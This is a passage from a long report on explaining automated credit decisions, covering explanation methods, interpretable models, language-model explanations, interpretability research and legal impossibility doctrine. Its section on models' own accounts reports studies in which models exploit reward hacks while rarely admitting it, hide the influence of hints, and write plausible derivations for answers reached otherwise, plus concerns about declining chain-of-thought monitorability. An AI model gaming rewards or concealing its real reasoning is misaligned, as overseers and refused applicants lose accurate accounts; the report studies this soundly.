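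The results cover only tabular data, not text or language models. The two-test example shows that even an informative explanation can be useless to its reader.

### Explanations that leave nothing out

A longer explanation could in principle describe everything a system does. Suzuki and Wang prove a minimum length for such an explanation. Their theorem means that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the system performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret it. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the system's output probabilities to any precision. For interpretability, they require only that the explanation be short, and they do not define the term.

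The reasoning resembles data compression. Anyone who has the explanation can rebuild the right output from a short additional code, and the code is shorter the more probable the system considers that output. Together, the explanation and the code cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the output from the input:

$$-\log Q(y\mid x)+L\,|e_x|+2\log(L\,|e_x|+1)\;\ge\;C(y\mid x)+c$$

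Q(y | x) is the probability the system gives to the right output y for input x. The explanation e<sub>x</sub> has |e<sub>x</sub>| characters of at most L bits each, C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program, and c is a constant.

This is a serious limit for a system that writes essays or draws pictures, because the shortest program for a good essay may be very long, but it hardly affects a scoring model. The right output for a loan application is either "repays" or "defaults", and a short program can print either word. The right-hand side of the inequality therefore never exceeds a small constant, so the inequality rules out nothing of interest.

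Rao shows that any explanation of a whole scoring model that is simpler than the model itself must be wrong about at least one possible applicant. Rao also shows that, for models whose score changes at a limited rate, the complexity an explanation needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a model with three hundred features may have no short and accurate summary.

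Suzuki and Wang name two ways to work around the theorem. An explanation can give up complete faithfulness and cover only the behaviour that matters for the use in question, or the operator can accept a weaker surrogate model that is simple enough to explain completely. US credit law already takes the first approach by requiring principal reasons. The theorem applies only to complete faithfulness, so it does not limit how good a slightly unfaithful explanation could be.

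### Methods that disagree

A lender that needs four principal reasons can get different lists from different explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan denial in which one method showed that a bankruptcy contributed to the decision and another showed that it counted against denial.

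The team then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across different types of model. It measured this partly by the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If two methods share two of their top four features, the score is 0.5, and half of the reasons in a US refusal letter based on those features would depend on the choice of method. In a separate online study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

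The samples are small and the study is more than four years old, but the methods still disagree because they define importance differently. SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's score and an average score among the model's inputs. LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, scores them all and fits a weighted sum to the results. Both can be correct by their own definition and still rank the reasons differently. A lender cannot know whether its results are similar enough to those of the methods in the official US commentary unless it compares methods on its own model. Once it has done so, it may be tempted to choose the most convenient one.

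LIME can also give different reasons for the same refusal on a second run, because its altered copies are random, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* notes. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) measured how robust explanations of a neural network were on several datasets, two of them from banking and home-equity credit. On both, the average scores for LIME and SHAP were low enough for the study to class them as highly unstable. On a third dataset, known as "adult", they scored 17.8 and 13.5, while DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internals, scored 85.0. Credit data may be particularly difficult because defaulters are usually a small minority. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites a finding that LIME and SHAP explanations in credit scoring become less stable as the classes become more unequal in size.

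### A ranking for the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) offer practitioners a way to choose an explanation method. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation omits real influences, whether similar cases get similar explanations and whether the explanation is short. They weighted the properties according to their reading of each article of the Act and excluded methods that give the wrong kind of explanation, such as whole-model summaries when the duty is to explain one decision.

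For Article 86, the duty to the affected person, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1. Anchors scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP values to build if-then rules, scored 0.67. The formula also gives DiCE, a counterfactual method, 0.67. For Articles 13 and 14, on transparency to deployers and human oversight, SHAP again scored highest, at 0.84.

The ratings are judgements based on earlier literature. ChatGPT supplied the initial figures, and the researchers changed every one. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

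SHAP ranks first partly because it gets full marks for naming all the real influences and no false ones. In the two-test example it does this under both rules, but the applicant still cannot tell which rule she faces. The ranking therefore measures how accurately an explanation describes the model without considering what a reader can infer about the model from it.

SHAP's lead also depends on its rating of 4 out of 5 for stability. Sovrano and colleagues justify this rating by saying that SHAP is usually stable for a fixed model and input, but they define stability as similar inputs getting similar explanations. The results in *Beyond single-model XAI* suggest a much lower rating. With a rating of 1, SHAP's total for Article 86 would drop to 0.67, just behind anchors. Sovrano and colleagues checked that the ranking holds when the legal weights change, but they did not vary the ratings.

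### What would overturn a refusal

An applicant who contests a loan refusal has to show that it was wrong in her case. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König distinguish two kinds of mistake. The lender may have refused someone who would have repaid, or it may have misjudged the evidence, because people with her true features repay often enough to meet the lender's own cut-off.

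People often look for a model's mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. For example, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which seems wrong. The three researchers prove that such a conflict, even when common sense is right, shows only that the model's probability is wrong for some input similar to hers. A suspicious counterfactual or anchor can show a little more, that the model makes a wrong decision about somebody similar to her. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so the lender can admit the fault and still refuse her the loan.

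They propose three kinds of evidence that bear on her case. One is disagreement among models. Lenders make arbitrary choices during training, such as the random starting point, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but treat some individuals differently. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve her and 70 would refuse, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. The split shows that her result depended partly on luck, and the lender would need a reason for preferring its own model, though this does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong.

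She could also show that the lender had her facts wrong and that the correct facts would have led to approval. For that, she needs to see her data and learn what the model would have decided with the corrected figures. Or she could present relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. Because the model has no input for it, she has to persuade the lender that this evidence changes her prospects enough to justify approval.

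Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly conclude that a counterfactual the lender selects is an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. If the lender has recorded a stranger's debt under an applicant's name, telling her that she would have been approved if she earned €200 more will not reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

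The theorems of Günther and colleagues concern what someone can infer about cases for which she has no model output. They do not rule out this remedy, because an applicant who submits her corrected file to the model gets the output for that file and does not have to infer it.

Freiesleben, Meding and König argue that EU data protection law may already give people a right to all this evidence, because the right to contest an automated decision would be ineffective without it. They concede that this would burden the lender, which would have to train several models and respond to new evidence. Repeated questions could also expose how its model works. The case for giving people access to their own data and answers to a few test questions is stronger than the case for training a hundred extra models, because such access would burden the lender less and follows more directly from the court's requirement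 to explain the procedure "actually applied".

### Models that need no separate explanation

Much of this difficulty comes from explaining a complicated model after it has been built. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop doing this for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models from the start.

The two-test example shows that SHAP values are more useful when the applicant knows the model's structure. If the lender says that its score is the sum of a separate contribution from each test, the SHAP values of −0.125 and −0.125 fit only one rule, which gives 0.25 points for each test passed. The applicant can then work out that she would score 0.5 and get the loan if she passed both tests, but would not get it if she passed only one.

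A generalised additive model extends this idea to many features. It fits a curve to each feature and adds up the values, so a lender can print the curve for income and show each applicant where she falls on it. A common variant, the GA<sup>2</sup>M, adds surfaces for pairs of features and can capture, for instance, that a missed instalment matters less at a high income. Scorecards are simpler still, and *How Simple Can It Get?* describes software that learns short scorecards with whole-number points directly from data.

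Recent tests suggest that transparent models often lose only a modest amount of accuracy. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an extended GA<sup>2</sup>M on a large benchmark of tabular tasks and found that it ranked in the top third, against 29 other methods for predicting numbers and 32 for predicting categories. They also report that its additive structure helps when the data change after training, as a lender's data might in a recession. In credit scoring, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reviews a decade of comparisons and describes the lead of tree ensembles over regularised logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model, as "material but not overwhelming". Tree ensembles also outperformed neural networks on typical credit data in those comparisons, so a lender that uses a neural network for such data may be giving up transparency without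 gaining accuracy.

No single interpretable method suits every lender. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, the methods' ranking could be predicted from the characteristics of the data, and additive models called Explainable Boosting Machines and short learned formulas ranked highest. The study did not find the same predictability when the task was to sort cases into classes, as lenders do when they separate likely defaulters from other borrowers. Methods that aim for very compact models took much longer to train.

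Additive models can also become unreadable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that the surfaces in popular GA<sup>2</sup>Ms are often so jagged that practitioners cannot interpret them or compare them with their knowledge of the subject. This is the practical counterpart of the theorem that SHAP is uninformative for sums of trees with unlimited depth. If the curve can jump anywhere between €2,000 and €2,100, you cannot infer what an income of €2,100 would contribute from what €2,000 contributed. Koike restricts each surface to a single smooth hill or dip. On six benchmarks, the restricted model matched the accuracy of ordinary additive models and came close to that of GA<sup>2</sup>Ms.

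### Explanations with guarantees

A lender that keeps its complex model can still tell an applicant how far she may rely on an explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to each explanation. Whoever writes the card first proves a mathematical guarantee about the explanation, then translates it into plain statements of what the reader may and may not conclude. The paper works out one card for counterfactuals in loan decisions and another for SHAP in medical diagnosis, and argues that the cards could help firms meet their duties under the AI Act.

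The results of Günther and colleagues suggest that a lender could use a loan card to guarantee approval for a range of income increases. Suppose an applicant needs a score of 0.5 and would score 0.54 if her monthly income were €200 higher. If the lender can guarantee that each euro of monthly income changes the score by at most 0.001, then any increase between €160 and €240 would also secure the loan, provided nothing else changes. Without that guarantee, she knows only that an increase of exactly €200 would be enough.

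Ulrike von Luxburg, who worked on the informativeness theorems, is due to present a similar remedy at the machine learning conference NeurIPS on 9 December 2026. In her abstract (NeurIPS, 2026), she questions the use of post-hoc explanations for complex models in a legal context and suggests adding concrete, valid interpretations to these explanations.

Such a promise is easier to make for some models than for others. A tree ensemble's score moves in jumps, so its change per euro has no limit. The lender would have to check directly that a whole range of incomes leads to approval. Statistical guarantees are more widely available but weaker. *CONFEX* (2025) generates counterfactuals with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to attach an error rate to a prediction. A simple version can recommend a combination of facts that hardly any past applicant had, and the error rate no longer holds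 there. Unless the facts take only discrete values, a guarantee for every possible applicant is mathematically impossible without further assumptions, so *CONFEX* provides one that holds approximately among similar applicants.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) constructs a reliable model and a compromised one that have the same accuracy and calibration in testing but differ in accuracy once in use. A check on their explanations can tell them apart beforehand, which no check on their predictions can do. The proposed certificate sets a minimum for how faithful the explanations are and a maximum for how much they change when the input changes slightly.

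All these guarantees require access to the model, and some require control over how it is built. A lender that buys a score can ask for a limit on the score's rate of change, but only the vendor could build that limit into the model's design.

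## What can be explained about a language model

A lender that pastes loan applications into a language model gets reasons with each decision, but it has fewer ways to check them than a lender that uses an ensemble of trees. *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that current explainable AI (XAI) methods cannot meet the legal requirements for such systems. It considers six sets of rules, including those of the EU, the US and the UK. Its objections are that exact SHAP values take too long to compute on text, that LIME ranks inputs differently from one run to the next, and that language models' accounts of their own reasoning are unfaithful.

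### From table cells to words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Exact SHAP values require an average score for every combination of fixed and varying inputs, so each extra input doubles the work. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations. A short loan application of 600 tokens has 2<sup>600</sup> combinations, a 181-digit number and far too many for any computer to work through.

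The objection is weaker when the application is mostly a form. The lender can treat each field, such as income or time in the job, as a single input and estimate SHAP values from a sample of combinations of fields. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) presents an efficient way to run SHAP on language models that classify financial records, and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses SHAP to compare language models with gradient-boosted trees on loan data. These SHAP values have the same limits as those for any other complex model. They may also change with the wording of the prompt or the way the form is turned into text, so the lender would have to keep both fixed.

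Free text is harder to explain than a table, where someone has decided beforehand what each column means. Suppose the applicant adds a note: "I was off work for four months after my second child, but I have been back full-time since March." SHAP or LIME would give "off", "child" and "but" a number each. Deleting one of these words changes or garbles the sentence, so the numbers partly describe how the model responds to text that nobody would write. A high number for "child" could also reflect either the months without pay, which a lender may consider, or the child, which could be discrimination.

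### The model's own account

Asking the model for its reasons can avoid this difficulty, since it can reply in terms that people understand. But Guo and colleagues cite two experiments as evidence against trusting the reply. In one, only 1 of 426 biased outputs acknowledged the feature that had biased it. In the other, models learned to exploit reward hacks, which are flaws in training that let a model score well without doing the task properly, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

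The first figure appears to come from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by Turpin and colleagues. In one test, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models often chose (A) for new questions, but justified that choice with reasoning about the question itself.

The second figure matches a result in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on tasks that rewarded planted wrong answers, and in most of these tasks its reasoning almost never mentioned that it was exploiting the reward. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out that this happened even though nobody had trained the model against a monitor, which could have taught it to hide this.

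Chen and colleagues also put hints about the answer into prompts for two finished models. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* puts the rate well under 20%. Both papers could be right if the rates for most individual hints were lower than the averages.

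Newer measurements are much higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested twelve reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In 10,276 cases a hint influenced the answer, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, nearly twice its earlier result, so much of the difference between under 1% and 70% may come from the choice of hints and the scoring. The results therefore don't establish a rise of that size over three years. *Lie to Me* used a language model, Claude Sonnet, to judge whether a text acknowledged the hint. A second scoring procedure raised the result for GPT-OSS-120B from 84.9% to 94.7% and lowered the result for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0% to 71.9%.

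Even 70% would be a poor rate for refusal letters. In 3,115 cases the reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer, and a reader of the text alone could not have known which cases these were.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any short account of a model's computation has to leave parts out. The study ran other tests on explanations that had failed the hint test. One of these replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler to see whether the answer changes. Some of the explanations passed, so their written steps did contribute to the answer. An explanation that fails the hint test has therefore omitted something, but the rest of it may still be true.

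This distinction matters less to the refused applicant than to a computer scientist. US law lets a lender leave out minor factors, but not a principal reason. If her neighbourhood decided the outcome, a letter that describes only how the model weighed her debts does not comply, even if the description is accurate. Generating more text may not reveal the missing reason. For two of the hints in the study, one placed in metadata and one marked by black squares, generating more chains of thought did little or nothing to reveal the hint.

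The written steps can also be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that make a mistake in their written reasoning but still reach the right answer, because they correct the mistake in computation that the text doesn't show. A model might write that the applicant's debts take up 28% of her income, which is low enough for approval, but still refuse her for excessive debt because the true figure is 48%.

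A language model can explain a decision it did not make. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it. Veldanda then asked the models to justify the opposite decision on the same facts and received a text in 396 of 400 cases, with the other four lost to technical errors.

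Veldanda mainly tested whether explanations change when only the person's name changes, and found an average difference of 30 words in length. This is weak evidence of bias, because the test counted differences in either direction, and a harmless edit to the prompt could also have changed the length.

### Decisions that need no written reasoning

A chain of thought is most revealing when the model has to write it to reach the answer, as may be the case when multiplying two long numbers. A model can probably weigh a dozen figures on a loan form without writing out its reasoning, so credit decisions are among the tasks for which a chain of thought is least dependable.

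More tasks are moving into this group. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites a finding by OpenAI that an overseer can learn less about what the model is doing from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

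OpenAI expects models to keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures that they call imperfect: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models performed better without written reasoning when they were better at basic text prediction and after some design changes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could increase its control over its chain of thought, as could training on text from other models.

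### Tracing a computation through the network

Researchers can also look for reasons inside the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes how Anthropic's researchers mapped Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation and found cases in which the model started from an answer it had been given and wrote a plausible derivation of it. The maps showed that the model had not reached the answer through the steps it wrote.

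Researchers build such a map by working backward from the output. A network consists largely of neurons, small units that each combine many numbers into one, called an activation. Software estimates how much each activation contributed to the output, then how much earlier activations contributed to those, and drops the weak connections. The activations and connections that remain form a circuit. Because a circuit can be plausible but wrong, researchers then test it by switching off or changing parts of it and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

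Results can be quite clear for narrow tasks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control how a model handles one grammar task. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, so a researcher can follow the model from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

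Anthropic reported in March 2025 that the circuits it traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried. Understanding one circuit took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. A loan application has hundreds of words, and a lender may refuse thousands of people a month. AI agents can now do part of this work, which will probably reduce the time needed but won't necessarily increase the share of prompts that can be explained.

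Interpretability methods can also find patterns that mean nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a study in which standard brain-scan analysis detected responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. They note that several popular interpretability methods, including some causal analyses, likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. A lender that offered a circuit as evidence in court should expect the other side to ask for those tests and a statement of uncertainty.

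### More readable neurons

For years most researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong units to study. A well-known neuron in one image model, for example, fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have more concepts to represent than neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations in more readable units, and studied those instead.

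*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread its evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

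*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), provides firmer tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. When the team disabled a neuron, substituting activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

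Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on seemingly unrelated text about the Gospel writer and about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but it contributes the name "John" in both cases.

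Being able to interpret a model's individual neurons is not yet enough to explain its decisions. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their error may rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold.

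An average over ordinary text is also weak evidence about a borderline case. The activations that the 2.9% test discards could change the answer for an applicant whose chances are evenly balanced.

Explaining how a whole network behaves on every input remains much further off. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic pursue this aim with a single-layer network, whereas commercial models have dozens of layers. One obstacle is that many connections between the readable parts of a network do nothing useful, and anyone interpreting the network has to distinguish them from the ones that matter.

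Two leading interpretability teams have shifted away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's group turned to more immediate safety problems during 2025, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. Its team now prioritises detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

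### Monitoring with internal tools

These aims suit a lender's risk department better than its customers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models fine-tuned for a special purpose.

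In the Risk.net podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), the two Barclays quantitative analysts discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal parts. A monitor of this kind could alert a bank that its model has begun to respond to something it should ignore, but it would not by itself show a refused applicant which facts decided her case.

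A bank could also look for neurons that respond to neighbourhood or ethnicity, switch them off and see which refusals change. Any change would be useful evidence for a regulator, but finding none would prove less, because the same information could pass through neurons the bank had not identified. The bank would also need access to the model's internals, which it does not have if it rents a closed model from a vendor.

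Changing one field in the application and running the model again takes less work than examining the chain of thought or a circuit, and is often more useful for explaining an individual refusal. The lender can do this even with a rented model, as long as it saves the application and the prompt and the vendor keeps the same version available. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the lender should repeat each run or compare the probabilities of "approve" and "refuse".

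### Whether the gap is widening

None of the duties that apply to lending requires an account of the model's internal mechanism, so "fundamental incompatibility", as Guo and colleagues describe the mismatch between law and technology, is too strong for lending. It is also not clear that legislators are demanding deeper explanations than before. Colorado lowered its requirement in 2026, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, although its new credit directive extended the right to an explanation to more decisions.

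Language models' written reasoning is likely to become a less dependable source of explanation as models need it less, while researchers are getting better at reading models' internal parts. How well a lender can explain a decision in a refusal letter also depends on the system it uses. If it replaces a scorecard with a language model, the gap between the explanation the law requires and the one it can give widens immediately, even in a year when interpretability improves.

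An auditor could sample refusal letters, change one field in each application at a time to the value of a typical approved borrower, and record how far the model's probability of refusal falls. A letter would fail if it omitted a field that had a larger effect than one of the reasons it gave. If auditors ran the same test every year on the models lenders use, the share of failing letters would show whether the gap is growing. The hint studies cannot show this, because their tests differ and their questions are not credit decisions.

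If an applicant must pass two tests to get the loan and has failed both, changing either field alone has no effect, so the measure misses both fields unless the auditor also tries changing some pairs. But the measure applies equally to a scorecard, an ensemble and a language model.

The table compares the three models at each level of legal demand, assuming the lender has full access to its model and has kept the inputs. A demand counts as met only if the lender can both produce the explanation and check it.

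| Level of demand | Scorecard | Ensemble of trees | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's role in the decision | **Met.** The lender's procedures show what the score was used for. | **Met.** The same records are enough. | **Met.** The lender can record the prompt, the output and what staff did with it. |
| Principal reasons | **Met.** The points show them once the lender has chosen a comparison group. | **Partly met.** Methods can rank the factors, but their rankings differ. | **Partly met.** Reruns can test each field, but free text has no fixed list of factors, and the model's own reasons may omit one that mattered. |
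| Logic applied | **Met.** The table of points is the logic. | **Partly met.** A computer can check what would happen over a range of incomes, but the full rule is too long to explain. | **Unmet**, unless courts accept answers to single "what if" questions. No method gives a verified account of how the facts led to the result. |
| Internal mechanism (no law requires it) | **Met.** The mechanism is a sum that anyone can do by hand. | **Partly met.** People can read every tree but cannot take in hundreds together. | **Unmet.** Researchers can trace narrow tasks, but not a whole credit decision. |

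## When impossibility excuses a legal duty and when it bars the activity

A lender that uses a language model to decide loan applications may be legally required to explain the logic it applied to a refused applicant, but no known method can produce an explanation that anyone could check. The lender's natural defence is the maxim that the law does not compel the impossible. *Vagueness as Impossibility* (Mannheimer, 2019) traces the maxim to the English judge Edward Coke, who recognised it in *Bonham's Case* more than four centuries ago. California added it to its Civil Code in 1872. When someone cannot perform a legal duty, courts and legislators sometimes excuse them and sometimes forbid the activity that gave rise to the duty.

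### Why laws should be possible to obey

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the maxim its best-known defence in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He argued that laws exist to guide conduct, so people must be able to find them, understand them, know them in advance and carry them out. A rule that demands the impossible looks like a law but cannot guide anyone. Fuller noted that a teacher can set more work than pupils can finish and praise them for coming close, but an official must either punish people who could not have obeyed or overlook the breach. If he overlooks it often enough, people learn to ignore the law.

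*Protecting Consumers from the Rule of Law*, a Double Aspect blog post on two Canadian disclosure laws, describes another reaction, in which firms stop making the claims that a law regulates. Under Canada's Competition Act, firms now face very large penalties for environmental claims about their business that they cannot support by an "internationally recognized methodology". Firms could not tell which methodologies would count, and many stopped making such claims. This broke no law, but the legislature had wanted firms to make true claims. The post concedes that the problem may be that the requirement is vague, more than that it is impossible to meet.

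Its other example is weaker. Quebec requires retailers to give buyers information about maintaining and repairing goods, and a trade representative called this "physically and logistically impossible" for a shop with up to 70,000 products. Printing that many sheets is expensive but possible. Fuller's argument is much less persuasive against a duty that is merely expensive, because such a duty can still guide conduct.

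Mannheimer argues that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process already contains a version of the maxim. The US Supreme Court strikes down criminal statutes that are too vague, and Mannheimer reads those it has rejected over the past century as generally requiring people to match their conduct to facts they could not know or standards they could not work out. This argument would help a lender little, because it concerns criminal penalties and because a lender that must give an applicant "specific reasons" knows what the law requires, even if its model does not supply those reasons.

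### Whether a legal duty implies the ability to perform it

Philosophers call the maxim's moral counterpart "ought implies can". Wilmot-Smith argued in *Law, 'Ought', and 'Can'* (2023) that legal duties do not follow this principle and that this makes a legal system better. He gives debts as one kind of example, since a borrower who has lost everything still owes the money.

The other kind is the duty to take care. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*, a man of below-average intelligence put a hayrick at the edge of his land, where it caught fire and burned down his neighbour's house. The court judged him by the caution of a man of ordinary prudence, which may have been more than he could manage. Wilmot-Smith defends this approach by appealing to the law's ability to guide people, the same value Fuller relied on. Courts and insurers can apply one common standard far more easily than they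 can establish what a particular person was capable of at the time. If the law tailored every duty to individual ability, people would find it harder to know what anyone's duty was.

Kahn replies in *Legal Obligation and Ability* that Wilmot-Smith has counted only the guidance that courts and insurers receive. The person under the duty gets none from a standard she cannot meet. Another reason to keep duties within people's abilities is that the state enforces them by coercion, and no threat can make someone do what she cannot. Kahn adds that a court need not investigate everyone's abilities. It can presume that the defendant was able to do what an ordinary person can, and leave her to prove otherwise.

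That presumption would suit a duty to explain. A regulator cannot easily find out what a particular lender can explain, but it could presume that lenders can explain their refusals and require any lender that says it cannot to produce evidence. The point about coercion is weaker here, because a fine can make a lender stop using a model that nobody understands, even though it cannot make the lender explain it. The man with the hayrick had no such alternative, since he could not make himself more intelligent.

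### California's microstamping law

The gun industry has tested the maxim against a California statute. Since 1999, the state's Unsafe Handgun Act has allowed companies to make, import and sell only the handguns on an official list, with up to a year in jail for violations. In 2007 the legislature added a requirement, known as microstamping, for semiautomatic pistols not yet on the list. Each pistol had to carry microscopic characters giving its make, model and serial number in at least two places inside, and to imprint them on every cartridge case it fired, so that police who found a case at a crime scene could identify the gun.

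The requirement was to begin on 1 January 2010, provided that the state's Department of Justice certified the technology as "available to more than one manufacturer unencumbered by any patent restrictions". One company owned the patent. A member of its board had promised free licences, and legislators added the condition to ensure that other manufacturers could use the technology. The department issued its certificate on 17 May 2013 after reviewing only the patents. The duty therefore took effect although no official had found that a pistol could do what the law required.

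Gun makers maintained that compliance with California's microstamping law was impossible. Pew Pew Tactical's *Federal Review Finds Microstamping Technology Isn’t Reliable* quotes court filings by two chief executives. Smith & Wesson's chief executive wrote that the law required the technology "to perform at a level that it cannot", and Ruger's wrote that no workable microstamping technology existed. Both companies had an obvious interest in defeating the law, but if compliance had been easy, neither would have had much to gain by giving up new sales in California.

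### The ruling of 2018

The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association, asked the courts to declare the requirement unenforceable because the Civil Code provides that "[t]he law never requires impossibilities". A trial judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2016. The appeals court held that the industry could present its evidence and that judges could invalidate the requirement if compliance proved impossible.

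The state's highest court reversed that decision in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. State of California* (2018). Because the case had not reached the evidence stage, the judges assumed that compliance was impossible, but they still ruled against the industry.

The Civil Code describes its maxims as aids to applying its other provisions justly, not as limits on them. The Supreme Court of California concluded that judges may use the maxim to interpret a statute but not to void one. If judges find that the legislature did not mean a duty to cover people who are unable to perform it, they can read an unwritten exception into the statute, which otherwise stays in force.

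The judges gave examples of duties that courts had excused. California courts had excused people who missed a deadline for filing a lawsuit when they could not have met it, because the legislature had wanted to prevent avoidable delay. In 1931 the same court had excused an irrigation district from drainage work that would have ruined it, reasoning that legislators had never intended a district to "work its own destruction". That work was physically possible, so a ruinous cost can be enough to excuse a duty. But the party that pleads impossibility has to prove it. Butte County claimed in 1990 that it was too poor to pay its share of a welfare programme, and lost because the evidence did not support the claim.

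The gun makers could not use these precedents because the court found nothing in the text or purpose of the handgun law that would excuse them once the department had issued its certificate. The court expressed no view on two challenges that the industry had not brought, one under the Constitution and one against the certificate itself.

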